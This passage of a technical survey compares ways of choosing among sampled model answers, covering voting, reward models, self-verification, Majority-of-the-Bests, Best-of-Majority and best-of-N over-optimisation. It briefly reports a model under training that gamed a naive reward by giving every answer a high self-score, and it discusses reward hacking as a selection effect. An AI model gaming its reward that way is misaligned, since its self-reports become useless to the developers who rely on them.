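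The size of the format effect depends on the model. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on TextVQA, the vote scored 78.8%, the altered pictures 81.7% and the control 81.3%. Part of Qwen's much larger improvement may come from the scoring. The program cut reasoned responses off at 256 tokens and required the final answer to match a reference exactly, so long responses could have been marked wrong even when the model had read the text correctly.

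The method responded to the content of the pictures. Replacing the altered pictures with blank ones in an earlier run reduced accuracy on TextVQA from 87.7% to 7.9%. But a model can misread a cropped or brightened picture in the same way as the original, and the method gives such a consistent misreading a high score.

Zheng and Kurban also tried choosing the response with the highest self-certainty from a pool of 32. This did worse than the control in seven of eight tests across the two models. They did not test trained verifiers.

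### Reward models trained on images

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model to score each step of a solution to an image question. They collected about 400,000 solutions and labelled the steps automatically, using 16 continuations from each step. A candidate's score is the average of its step scores.

The table shows how best-of-8 with this reward model changed average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks.

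| Model that wrote the candidates | One draw | Best-of-8 with VisualPRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 | 5.9 |

For InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM beat majority voting by 2.4 points with eight candidates and by 3.1 with 128. Voting alone therefore accounts for about 6 of the 8.4 points in the table. A reward model trained on nearly the same data, but to score whole responses, did 1.5 points worse than VisualPRM with eight candidates and 4.3 points worse with 128.

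When InternVL2.5-8B judged its own candidates step by step, best-of-8 scored 33.2%, barely above the 33.0% from random choice. Using the much larger InternVL2.5-78B as the judge raised the score to only 34.2%. Both models gave most solutions similar scores because they marked most steps as correct. On human-labeled solutions, InternVL2.5-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for wrong ones.

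VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, which has no images, from 56.8% to 66.2%. Some of its benefit on image questions therefore probably comes from catching ordinary reasoning errors rather than mistakes in reading the image.

Wang, Guan and colleagues designed a verifier that checks the reading separately.

1. The generator states which visual fact each step depends on, if any, such as "the radius is 2".
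2. A second model extracts a list of facts from the picture, once per question.
3. A program compares the stated facts with the list and gives each a support score from 0 to 1. The geometric mean of these scores is the candidate's visual reliability, r.
4. A trained verifier gives each step a score from −1 to 1. The program multiplies the scores of steps that depend on the picture by 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))).

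If three stated facts each have a support score of 0.9, r is 0.9 and a step score of 0.8 becomes 0.79. If one of the three has no support, r falls to about 0.01 and the same step score becomes 0.006, which is practically neutral. One misread number, or one correct reading that the second model failed to extract, can therefore remove the credit for every step that uses the picture. A low r also moves negative step scores towards zero, which helps candidates that are wrong in several ways.

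The next table compares the two reward models on eight candidates per question from InternVL2.5-8B, in percent.

| Benchmark | One draw | VisualPRM | Verifier with visual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.5 | 68.5 | 76.3 |
| MathVision | 17.0 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| MathVerse, vision only | 22.8 | 35.8 | 29.5 |
| WeMath | 23.5 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| LogicVista | 36.4 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| MMMU | 56.2 | 60.2 | 67.8 |

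The verifier with visual checks does better than VisualPRM on four of the six benchmarks and averages 46.4%, compared with 45.1%. However, the VisualPRM results are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which suggests that Wang, Guan and colleagues copied them. They generated their own candidates by prompting for visual facts, which may explain part of the difference.

An experiment on judging single steps gives clearer evidence that a trained verifier can use a picture. With the picture and the extracted facts, the verifier scored 67.5, where random guessing scores 50. It scored 54.9 without the picture and 48.2 without the picture or the facts. The verifier had trained with pictures, so some of the drop may have occurred because input without one was unfamiliar. Still, the picture clearly mattered, unlike in Wu and colleagues' comparisons.

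Later results vary widely. *VRPRM* (2025) reports best-of-8 gains of 21.8 to 23.4 points over the original models on six benchmarks, using a reward model that reasons before it scores each step. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer generator, the improvements between reward models are much smaller. With 16 candidates, the method in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) averaged 53.05%, 0.81 points above a standard step-level reward model. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), the reward model checks each claim about the image against the picture, and a program cuts the response at a false claim so that the generator can try again from there.

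None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026. The strongest judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.1 on the step-judging test, about the same as Wang, Guan and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter verifier. Adding the team's visual checks raised Gemini's score to 68.6. Newer models may misread fewer pictures, but these experiments don't measure how well they recognise their remaining misreadings.

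### Training one model to answer and to score itself

A separate reward model takes extra training and memory. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (January 2026), Qiu, Jia and colleagues instead trained a single model to write its reasoning, its answer and then a score between 0 and 1 for use in best-of-N sampling.

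The obvious reward, 1 when the score agrees with the program's mark and 0 otherwise, failed. Once most answers were correct, the model could earn it by always giving a high score, and after 17 training steps almost every score was 1. Qiu and colleagues instead reward the model for ranking answers to the same question:

reward for score i = share of comparisons in which the better answer has the higher score

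Each comparison pairs response i with one whose correctness differs. Suppose two correct responses have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The score of 0.9 is higher than both wrong responses' scores, so it earns 1. The score of 0.6 is higher than only one of them, so it earns 0.5. If every response has the same score, each score earns 0.

When this ranking reward was added to the reward for a correct answer, the model could still earn the ranking reward by writing an obviously wrong answer and giving it a low score. The team therefore used the answer reward to train only how the model generates the reasoning and answer, and the ranking reward to train only how it generates the score.

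The fairest test compares selection by the model's own scores with a majority vote over candidates from the same model, which was trained from Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows accuracy in percent. A single sample scored 62.4% on MathVista and 47.7% on MMMU.

| Benchmark and selection method | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, highest self-score | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
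| MathVista, majority vote | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| MMMU, highest self-score | 50.8 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| MMMU, majority vote | 50.7 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

Self-verification beat voting every time, whereas it almost never did in Wu and colleagues' tests. But its lead on MathVista is only 7 to 15 questions out of 1,000, and it shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

The scores were also poor at separating correct from wrong answers across MathVista as a whole, with an AUROC of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. Training rewarded comparisons within a question, so the scores may be better at comparing answers to the same question than this figure suggests. They were more informative on AndroidControl, where each task is to choose the next action on a phone screen. The AUROC was 0.727, compared with 0.542 when the team trained on the sum of the two rewards. Best-of-8 raised the share of correct actions from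 70.9% to 72.7%.

The trained model's improved judgement did not carry over to another model's answers on MathVista. When it judged candidates from a version trained only to answer, best-of-8 scored 60.5%, below the 62.9% from a vote over that version's answers.

The method adds little computation because the score is only a few extra tokens at the end of each response. Qiu and colleagues found that it took 2.6 seconds per question with eight candidates, compared with 2.1 seconds for voting and 5.6 seconds for a separate round of judging. Joint training took about 10% longer than training the model only to answer.

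## Combining the scores of duplicate answers

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, regardless of how many other candidates reach the same final answer. A program can instead combine the scores of candidates that share a final answer and then choose among the answers. The answer it chooses can depend on how it combines the scores.

Suppose ten candidates give four different final answers. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

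| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | **4** | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 3 | **2.10** | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95, 0.25 | 2 | 1.20 | **0.95** | 0.60 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

Majority voting returns A. Score-weighted voting, which adds up each answer's scores, returns B. Ordinary best-of-N, which takes the maximum score, returns C, and taking the mean returns D.

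### What each rule assumes

Voting treats every candidate as equally likely to be correct. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain vote is optimal when all voters are equally accurate, and gives repeated draws from one model as an example. A useful score shows that some candidates are more likely to be correct than others, so their votes can be given more weight. For independent votes between two options, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). A voter who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Adding up the raw probabilities would count the first voter only 1.5 times as much.

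The mean ignores how often an answer occurs. Ahmadpour and colleagues use it in their description of best-of-N, where an answer that appears twice, with scores of 1 and 0.5, gets a combined score of 0.75. The second candidate agrees with the first but lowers the answer's score. In the ten-candidate example, an eleventh candidate that gave answer D with a score of 0.55 would reduce D's mean to 0.675, and B would win. (Ahmadpour and colleagues also mention the option of not combining the scores and taking the highest one.)

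Means also favour rare answers by chance. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to correctness, the mean of 16 scores has a standard deviation of only 0.025, while the score of an answer with one candidate still has a standard deviation of 0.1. When a pool contains many rare wrong answers, one of them is likely to score highly by chance. Wang and colleagues tested the mean on school mathematics problems in 2022, with length-normalised probabilities as scores. Choosing the answer with the highest mean was correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the sum and 56.5% for greedy decoding. Kang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they averaged self-certainty.

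The sum equals the number of votes multiplied by the mean score, so an answer with fewer votes can win only if its higher mean score more than makes up for the missing votes. A has 1.33 times as many votes as B, but B wins because its mean score is 1.47 times as high as A's.

The sum depends on the ratios between scores, so moving the zero of the scale can change which answer wins. Adding 1 to every score leaves the order of the candidates and the gaps between them unchanged, but the sums become 5.90 for A, 5.10 for B, 3.20 for C and 1.80 for D, so A wins. Subtracting 0.7 from every score gives −0.90, 0, −0.20 and 0.10, so D wins. Any candidate with an original score below 0.7 now lowers the sum for its answer.

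Reward models trained on pairs of responses have no natural zero, so a program should convert their scores to positive numbers before adding them, for example with the logistic function. Negative scores may explain why Rakhsha and colleagues found that summing reward-model scores was right only 54.9% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, while a plain vote was right 76.2% of the time. If each correct candidate scores −1 and each wrong one scores −2, a correct answer given by five candidates totals −5 and loses to a wrong answer given by one candidate, which totals −2.

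The maximum uses only the order of the scores, so adding 1 to all of them or squaring them leaves C in first place. But the choice depends on a single score, so C's other candidate, with 0.25, has no effect. Frequency still helps a little, since an answer with more candidates has more chances of a high score.

### Rules between a vote and a maximum

Several rules have a setting that controls how much the scores count. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives each candidate a weight proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is a temperature, and adds up the weights for each answer. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it cannot change the winner. In the example, the rule returns A at T = 1, B at T = 0.5 and C at T = 0.2.

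A program can also replace the scores with ranks. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes the weighted vote of Kang and colleagues this way, with a weight of (N − r + 1)^q for the candidate at rank r, where rank 1 is the highest score. With q = 0, every candidate counts equally and A wins. With q = 1, the totals are 14 for A, 21 for B, 11 for C and 9 for D, so B wins. With q = 4, C's top-ranked candidate outweighs B's three combined, so C wins. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule of this type for questions about audio recordings.

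*Pessimistic verification* starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty from answers with few votes:

score of answer a = (mean score of a) − α · ln N / (nₐ + 1)

Here nₐ is the number of candidates that gave the answer and α sets the strength of the penalty. With N = 10 and α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.23 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.58 for D. The penalized scores are 0.24, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.22, so the rule selects B. With α = 0 the rule is the mean, and with a very large α it becomes a vote.

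*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) rescales the mean scores and the vote counts so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the answers, then averages the two. B then scores 0.68, A and D score 0.50, and C scores 0.36.

At moderate settings all these rules return B, which has neither the most votes nor the highest score but does fairly well on both. B may still be wrong. The right setting depends on how informative the scores are, and a developer can measure this only on questions with known answers.

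### How much weighting helps

In October 2025, Montgomery and colleagues compared the rules on the same candidates and scores. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the candidates, and the team's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier scored them. The table gives accuracy in percent with 32 candidates per question and α = 0.5 for pessimistic verification.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench mathematics | GPQA |
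|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N scored lower than the plain vote on the three mathematics benchmarks, but weighting the votes by the same scores beat it on all four benchmarks. The verifier's scores therefore contained useful information that best-of-N discarded by relying on one candidate. The gains over the plain vote are modest, at 0.5 to 2.5 points, and on AIME they amount to less than one problem. The two combined rules performed too similarly to show which is better.

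*Beyond Confidence* (2026) made the same comparison for agents that search for documents before answering. With eight runs per question, a plain vote was right 67.3% of the time. Weighting each vote by how well the retrieved documents supported the answer gave 74.0%, and taking the run with the highest support score gave 69.3%. With DeepConf's confidence score, the figures were 70.0% and 60.7%. The paper attributes the difference to wrong answers that the documents seemed to support.

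Weighting votes by a model's own confidence does not always help. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight responses per question from eight open models on five benchmarks and weighted the votes by signals such as token probabilities, response length and a combination of six signals. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could have added at most 1.5 points.

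The narrow range of the weights partly explains this. If eight candidates split five to three, the three can win only if their mean weight is at least 1.67 times that of the five. Weights between 0.80 and 0.95 never differ by that much, so they only break ties. Montgomery and colleagues had more candidates, and their scores came from a verifier trained on correct and wrong solutions, which may explain why weighting helped there.

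Every rule that chooses among existing answers also has limited room to improve on a majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition questions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the responses included a correct answer only 43% of the time.

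For every 100 questions, then, a different rule could correct about 9 wrong votes but could spoil 78 right ones. If it corrects half of the 9, it must spoil fewer than 6% of the right ones to come out ahead. Ma and Zhang express this as

change in accuracy = (wrong votes corrected − right votes spoiled) / (number of questions)

In a separate test, they had the model judge the five most common answers four times each. They replaced the winning answer only when the model rejected it every time and accepted exactly one alternative every time. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Getting new evidence from programs worked better. The model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and they switched to an alternative if at least six programs returned it. This corrected 2.59 votes per 100 and made no correct votes wrong.

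### Majority-of-the-Bests

The answer best-of-N selects depends partly on luck, because a fresh set of candidates for the same question can produce a different winner. Running the whole procedure many times and returning the most common winner would remove much of this luck but multiply the computation. Majority-of-the-Bests, a method from Rakhsha and colleagues (November 2025), approximates those repeated runs by reusing one pool of N scored candidates.

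1. Pick m candidates at random from the pool, with replacement, so the same candidate can appear more than once.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate in this set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the answer recorded most often.

This kind of resampling, known in statistics as bootstrapping, requires no new text from the model and no new scores. A formula can even replace the random sets. Rank the candidates from the lowest score (k = 1) to the highest (k = N). The candidate at rank k wins a set if all m picks come from the lowest k candidates and at least one of them is candidate k itself. The probability of that is

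(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

In the ten-candidate example, B's candidates have ranks 6, 7 and 8. With m = 3, their probabilities of winning add up to 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.387. C's best candidate has rank 10 and wins with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and its other candidate adds 0.001. The table shows each answer's share for several values of m.

| Set size m | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.400** | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
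| 3 | 0.124 | **0.387** | 0.272 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | **0.410** | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.106 | **0.651** | 0.241 |

With one candidate per set, the method is a plain vote, and larger sets move the result towards best-of-N. Like the maximum, the method depends only on the order of the scores, so the position of zero on the scale doesn't affect the result.

The sets must be much smaller than the pool. If m = N, the top candidate appears in a set with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 0.651 for ten candidates and approaches 0.632 for large pools. It has the highest score in every set that contains it, so its answer always gets more than half of the total and the method returns the same answer as best-of-N. Fresh runs would rarely include that candidate. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the scores, the estimate becomes accurate when m grows with the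 pool but shrinks as a share of it.

Setting m to the square root of N meets the requirement, and gives m = 3 for ten candidates. Rakhsha and colleagues also describe a way to choose m automatically, by trying N, 0.75N, 0.75²N and so on, and picking the value at which the answers' shares change least from one step to the next. Both methods came close to the best possible m in their tests.

The method did better than best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups, which combined five benchmarks, three small language models and two reward models. The table shows accuracy in percent for one of the language models, Qwen2.5-3B, with a three-billion-parameter reward model, 128 candidates per question and m chosen automatically.

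| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 | 69.95 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 66.10 | 65.60 | 64.35 | 69.30 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.00 | 52.50 | 53.10 | 56.45 |
| GSM8K | 80.95 | 80.40 | 81.25 | 82.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.70 | 76.20 | 54.90 | 77.40 |

Best-of-N is often a weak baseline, and a weighted vote is a more demanding one. On MATH500, Majority-of-the-Bests beat best-of-N by 2.5 to 11.4 points across the six pairs of models, but its lead over the weighted vote was 0 to 2.5 points.

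The method makes a likely answer nearly certain, which helps only if that answer is correct. Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised true-or-false question and an unlimited number of candidates. Correct candidates get a score of 1 and wrong ones 0, plus random noise with an average of β. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, best-of-N is right with probability

e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p + e^(1/β) · p)

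For p = 0.3 and β = 1, best-of-N is right 54% of the time, so Majority-of-the-Bests is always right, while a plain vote is always wrong. If the noise doubles to β = 2, best-of-N is right 41% of the time, and Majority-of-the-Bests is always wrong because best-of-N now picks the wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines votes and scores in two stages. The method first discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold, then returns the remaining answer with the highest score. In the experiments, an answer's score is the mean score of its candidates. In the ten-candidate example, a threshold of 20% removes D, and B has the highest mean of the remaining answers. A threshold of 40% leaves only A.

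The filter works because a reward model can be badly wrong about a rare answer and still be accurate on average. Suppose the average squared error over all of a model's responses is 0.01. The error on an answer that makes up 25% of the responses can then be at most √(0.01/0.25) = 0.2, while the error on an answer that makes up 1% can be as large as 1, the full range of the scale.

Di and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. They consider a program that may submit up to k answers and measure its *regret*, which is how far the true quality of its best submitted answer falls below that of the correct answer. Let p be the probability that one draw gives the correct answer, ε² the reward model's average squared error, and δ its error on the correct answer. With a suitable threshold and enough candidates, which means about 1/p times a logarithmic factor,

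regret ≤ δ + (a constant and logarithmic factors) · √( ε² / (p · k) )

They also prove that the method is minimax optimal, meaning that no selection method can guarantee a substantially smaller regret in the worst case. For best-of-N, they construct cases in which the regret is at least proportional to √(N · ε² / k), up to a fixed ceiling. This bound has the number of candidates N where the other formula has 1/p, so drawing too many candidates can make best-of-N worse.

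Weighted voting can fail even when every score is exact. Suppose the correct answer has a true quality of 1 and makes up 10% of the candidates, while a flawed answer has a quality of 0.5 and makes up 30%. Their summed scores are in the ratio 0.10 to 0.15, so the flawed answer wins however many candidates the program draws. This example relies on partial credit, because if every wrong answer scored zero, the correct answer would have the largest sum.

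The guarantee requires a threshold of 0.75p, but nobody knows p for a new question. If the threshold is higher than the correct answer's share, the filter removes the correct answer. In practice, a low threshold provides much of the benefit. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B on MATH500, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, 500 candidates per problem and one submitted answer.

| Fewest candidates an answer needs | Accuracy (%) |
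|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 83.6 |
| 2 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 86.8 |
| 4 | 86.6 |
| 6 | 86.6 |
| 8 | 87.4 |
| Plain vote, for comparison | 86.4 |

Removing answers that appeared only once increased the number of problems solved by 12 out of 500. Di and colleagues label the first row best-of-N, but they appear to have averaged the scores within each answer there too, so the improvement may partly reflect the mean's tendency to favor rare answers. The best threshold solved five more problems than a plain vote, but the developers saw the test results for all thresholds, so one chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

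### Recognising that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer

All of these rules except the maximum require a program to identify which candidates share a final answer. Suppose B's three candidates end in "1/2", "0.5" and "0.50", and the program compares them as text. B splits into three answers with one candidate each, so the weighted vote returns A and Majority-of-the-Bests with m = 3 returns C. The maximum still returns C.

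A typical program works through increasingly expensive comparisons, similar to those in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026).

1. Extract the final answer from a fixed place, such as the text after "The answer is".
2. Remove differences in spacing, brackets and capital letters.
3. Convert numbers to a common form, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 all become the same fraction. Allow a small tolerance for rounded decimals.
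4. Compare lists, pairs and matrices element by element.
5. Compare formulas with algebra software. Two expressions are equal if their difference simplifies to zero, as with x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1).

For multiple-choice questions, comparing the option letters is usually enough.

Rules like these mostly fail by treating equal answers as different. *TinyV* (2025) lists equivalent answers that a rule-based checker failed to match, including "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", and intervals ending in +∞ and ∞. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several mathematics checkers and found that Math-Verify, an open-source tool, could fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

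*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for such programs. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. These figures come from comparing responses with a reference answer, so they are only a rough guide to how well a program groups candidates.

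Grouping can also introduce errors, because a false match merges two different answers and adds up their votes. The procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* also accepts x, x/100 and 100x as equal, to allow for percentages. That is reasonable when one of the two numbers is a known correct answer, but in a pool of candidates it would merge 5 with 500. With a tolerance, the groups may also depend on the order of comparison. If numbers within 0.01 of each other match, 1.00 matches 1.01 and 1.01 matches 1.02, but 1.00 does not match 1.02. Rounding every number to a fixed precision first avoids this, though two close values can still round to different numbers.

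A language model can handle the cases the rules miss. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) prompts the model to accept 1/2 for 0.5 and 32/3 for 10 2/3 but to be strict about numerical values and signs. Comparing all pairs of ten answers would take 45 calls, but comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group takes far fewer when most answers agree.

### When to select without combining

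Programs, proofs and essays rarely match word for word, and without duplicates the sum, mean and maximum of the scores all pick the same candidate. Comparing only the conclusions would not help with proofs, since every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same statement. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes other ways to define agreement, such as running programs on tests, asking a language model which response is most consistent with the rest, or linking similar responses in a graph. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tests a method that groups responses by meaning and returns a representative of the largest group. On open-ended text, neither this method nor the simpler ones tested improved on a single sampled response, because the responses varied too little.

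A nearly exact checker also makes combining unnecessary, because one accepted candidate is enough. Adding up scores can make a wrong answer win if rejected candidates keep a small positive score. For example, twelve candidates that share a wrong answer and score 0.1 each total 1.2, which beats a single correct candidate that scores 1. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, a vote among the accepted candidates is a sensible compromise.

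Sometimes the correct answer is rare but easy to recognise. On the AIME problem that only one of Zhao and colleagues' 200 candidates solved, taking each answer's maximum score selects the correct answer, which scored 0.98. Summing the scores would select it only if the 124 candidates that shared a wrong answer averaged below 0.008.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) reports that when exactly one candidate was correct, voting was right 15.6% of the time, while a model that read all the candidates and wrote a new answer was right 67.2% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from solving the problem again rather than from recognising the correct candidate. When two or more candidates were correct, voting was right 96.0% of the time and the model 88.7%, though that difference was not statistically significant.

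Duplicates are weak evidence when they repeat one mistake. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong candidates for the same question give the same answer:

collision index = Σ over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

where n is the number of wrong candidates and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If B is correct in the ten-candidate example, the seven wrong candidates split 4, 2 and 1, and the index is (12 + 2 + 0)/42, or 0.33.

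Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were the same in each comparison. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. For the eight-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The increase remained when he counted only questions that both versions often got wrong. Voting did not get worse overall, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. But on the questions they still got wrong, a large group of samples was more likely to share the same wrong answer. Selecting a single candidate helps on those questions only if the scorer can detect the shared mistake, which a model judging its own answers often can't do.

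Small pools may contain too few duplicates for combining their scores to help. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 per draw, it appears at least twice among four candidates only 35% of the time, compared with 97% among sixteen. With two candidates, different answers always tie in a vote, so only their scores can break the tie.

### When combining is safer

Combining is the better choice when the scores are noisy and the correct answer is common. Suppose A is correct in the ten-candidate example and the scores are unrelated to correctness. Best-of-N then picks one of the ten candidates at random, so it returns A only 40% of the time, while a vote always returns A. If the scores are somewhat informative, a weighted vote can use them without letting one overrated candidate determine the result.

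Rakhsha and colleagues sorted questions by how often the language model was right and how often the reward model ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one. Majority-of-the-Bests improved most on best-of-N where both models were good but not nearly perfect. Where the reward model was accurate but the language model rarely found the answer, using smaller sets lost some of the benefit of a large pool.

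A developer can find out which case applies by storing the candidates, their scores and their final answers for a set of questions with known answers, then applying every rule to the same data. This takes seconds and requires no further model calls. The developer should choose the rule and its settings on one part of the questions and measure accuracy on the rest, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

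## What changes as more candidates are drawn

Drawing more candidates raises coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, but it also gives the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong one. Accuracy can rise, level off or fall as N grows. The winning score tends to rise in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### The overstated winner

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and a scorer gives each its true value plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but best-of-N picks the highest, which exceeds the true value by about 1.77 on average. The excess is 1.03 with 4 candidates, 2.34 with 64 and 3.24 with 1,000.

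This happens with any noisy scorer, even an unbiased one. Self-verification bias is a separate problem, in which a model scores its own wrong answers too high even before any selection. A second, independent score for the winner can distinguish the two, because it will be right on average if noise was the only problem but still too high if the model is biased towards the answer.

When candidates differ in quality, choosing by a noisy score still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. For noise with a mean of zero, it is

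expected quality at score s = m + (s − m) · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

where m is the average quality. If both variances are 1, half of any lead in score is real. The best of 16 scores is then 2.50 above m on average, and the true quality of that candidate is 1.25 above m. With 64 candidates the figures are 3.31 and 1.66. The overstatement grows, but so does the quality, so noise of this kind never makes a larger N harmful.

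The overstatement causes trouble when a program compares the winning score with a fixed threshold. Suppose the true value of every candidate is 0 and the program returns an answer only if its score exceeds 2. A single candidate passes 2% of the time, the best of 16 passes 31% of the time, and the best of 64 passes 77% of the time, even though every candidate's true value is still 0.

### How far selection moves the output

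Best-of-N returns some responses more often than the model writes them and others less often. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the responses that best-of-N returns, where p is the probability that best-of-N returns a response and q is the probability that the model writes it.

Many papers have given its value as

log N − (N − 1)/N

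which is 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In their example, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-N returns the second with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

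The formula is accurate when every response is improbable, because its error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. Any particular long chain of reasoning has a tiny probability, so the formula is nearly exact for complete responses with distinct scores. The distribution of final answers can shift far less, because there may be only a few distinct answers.

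The bound depends only on N, so a reward model that scores long responses highly could move the output as far as one that scores correct responses highly. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best-of-N response scores higher than a single fresh draw, measured with the same scorer, with probability at most N/(N + 1). The limit is 94% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64, so quadrupling the candidates adds little even on the measure used to select the response.

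### Over-optimisation

Past some value of N, drawing more candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one can lower the true quality of the chosen answer. This effect is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues observed it in 2021 with more than 400 candidates, and Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series.

Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small reward model then chose among N candidates, and the large one measured the quality of its choice. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, following the curve

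quality gained = d · (α − β · d), where d = √( log N − (N − 1)/N )

α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 when d = 2, or about 148 candidates, and falls to 0.75 at d = 3, or about 22,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

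Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at about the same N.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

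√( min( log M, K ) )

For best-of-N, the KL divergence K from the base model is about log N − 1. More candidates help until log N reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. After that, the reward model doesn't contain enough information to choose among them. Adding comparisons also helps slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √(log M) from 3.03 to 3.39, or 12%.

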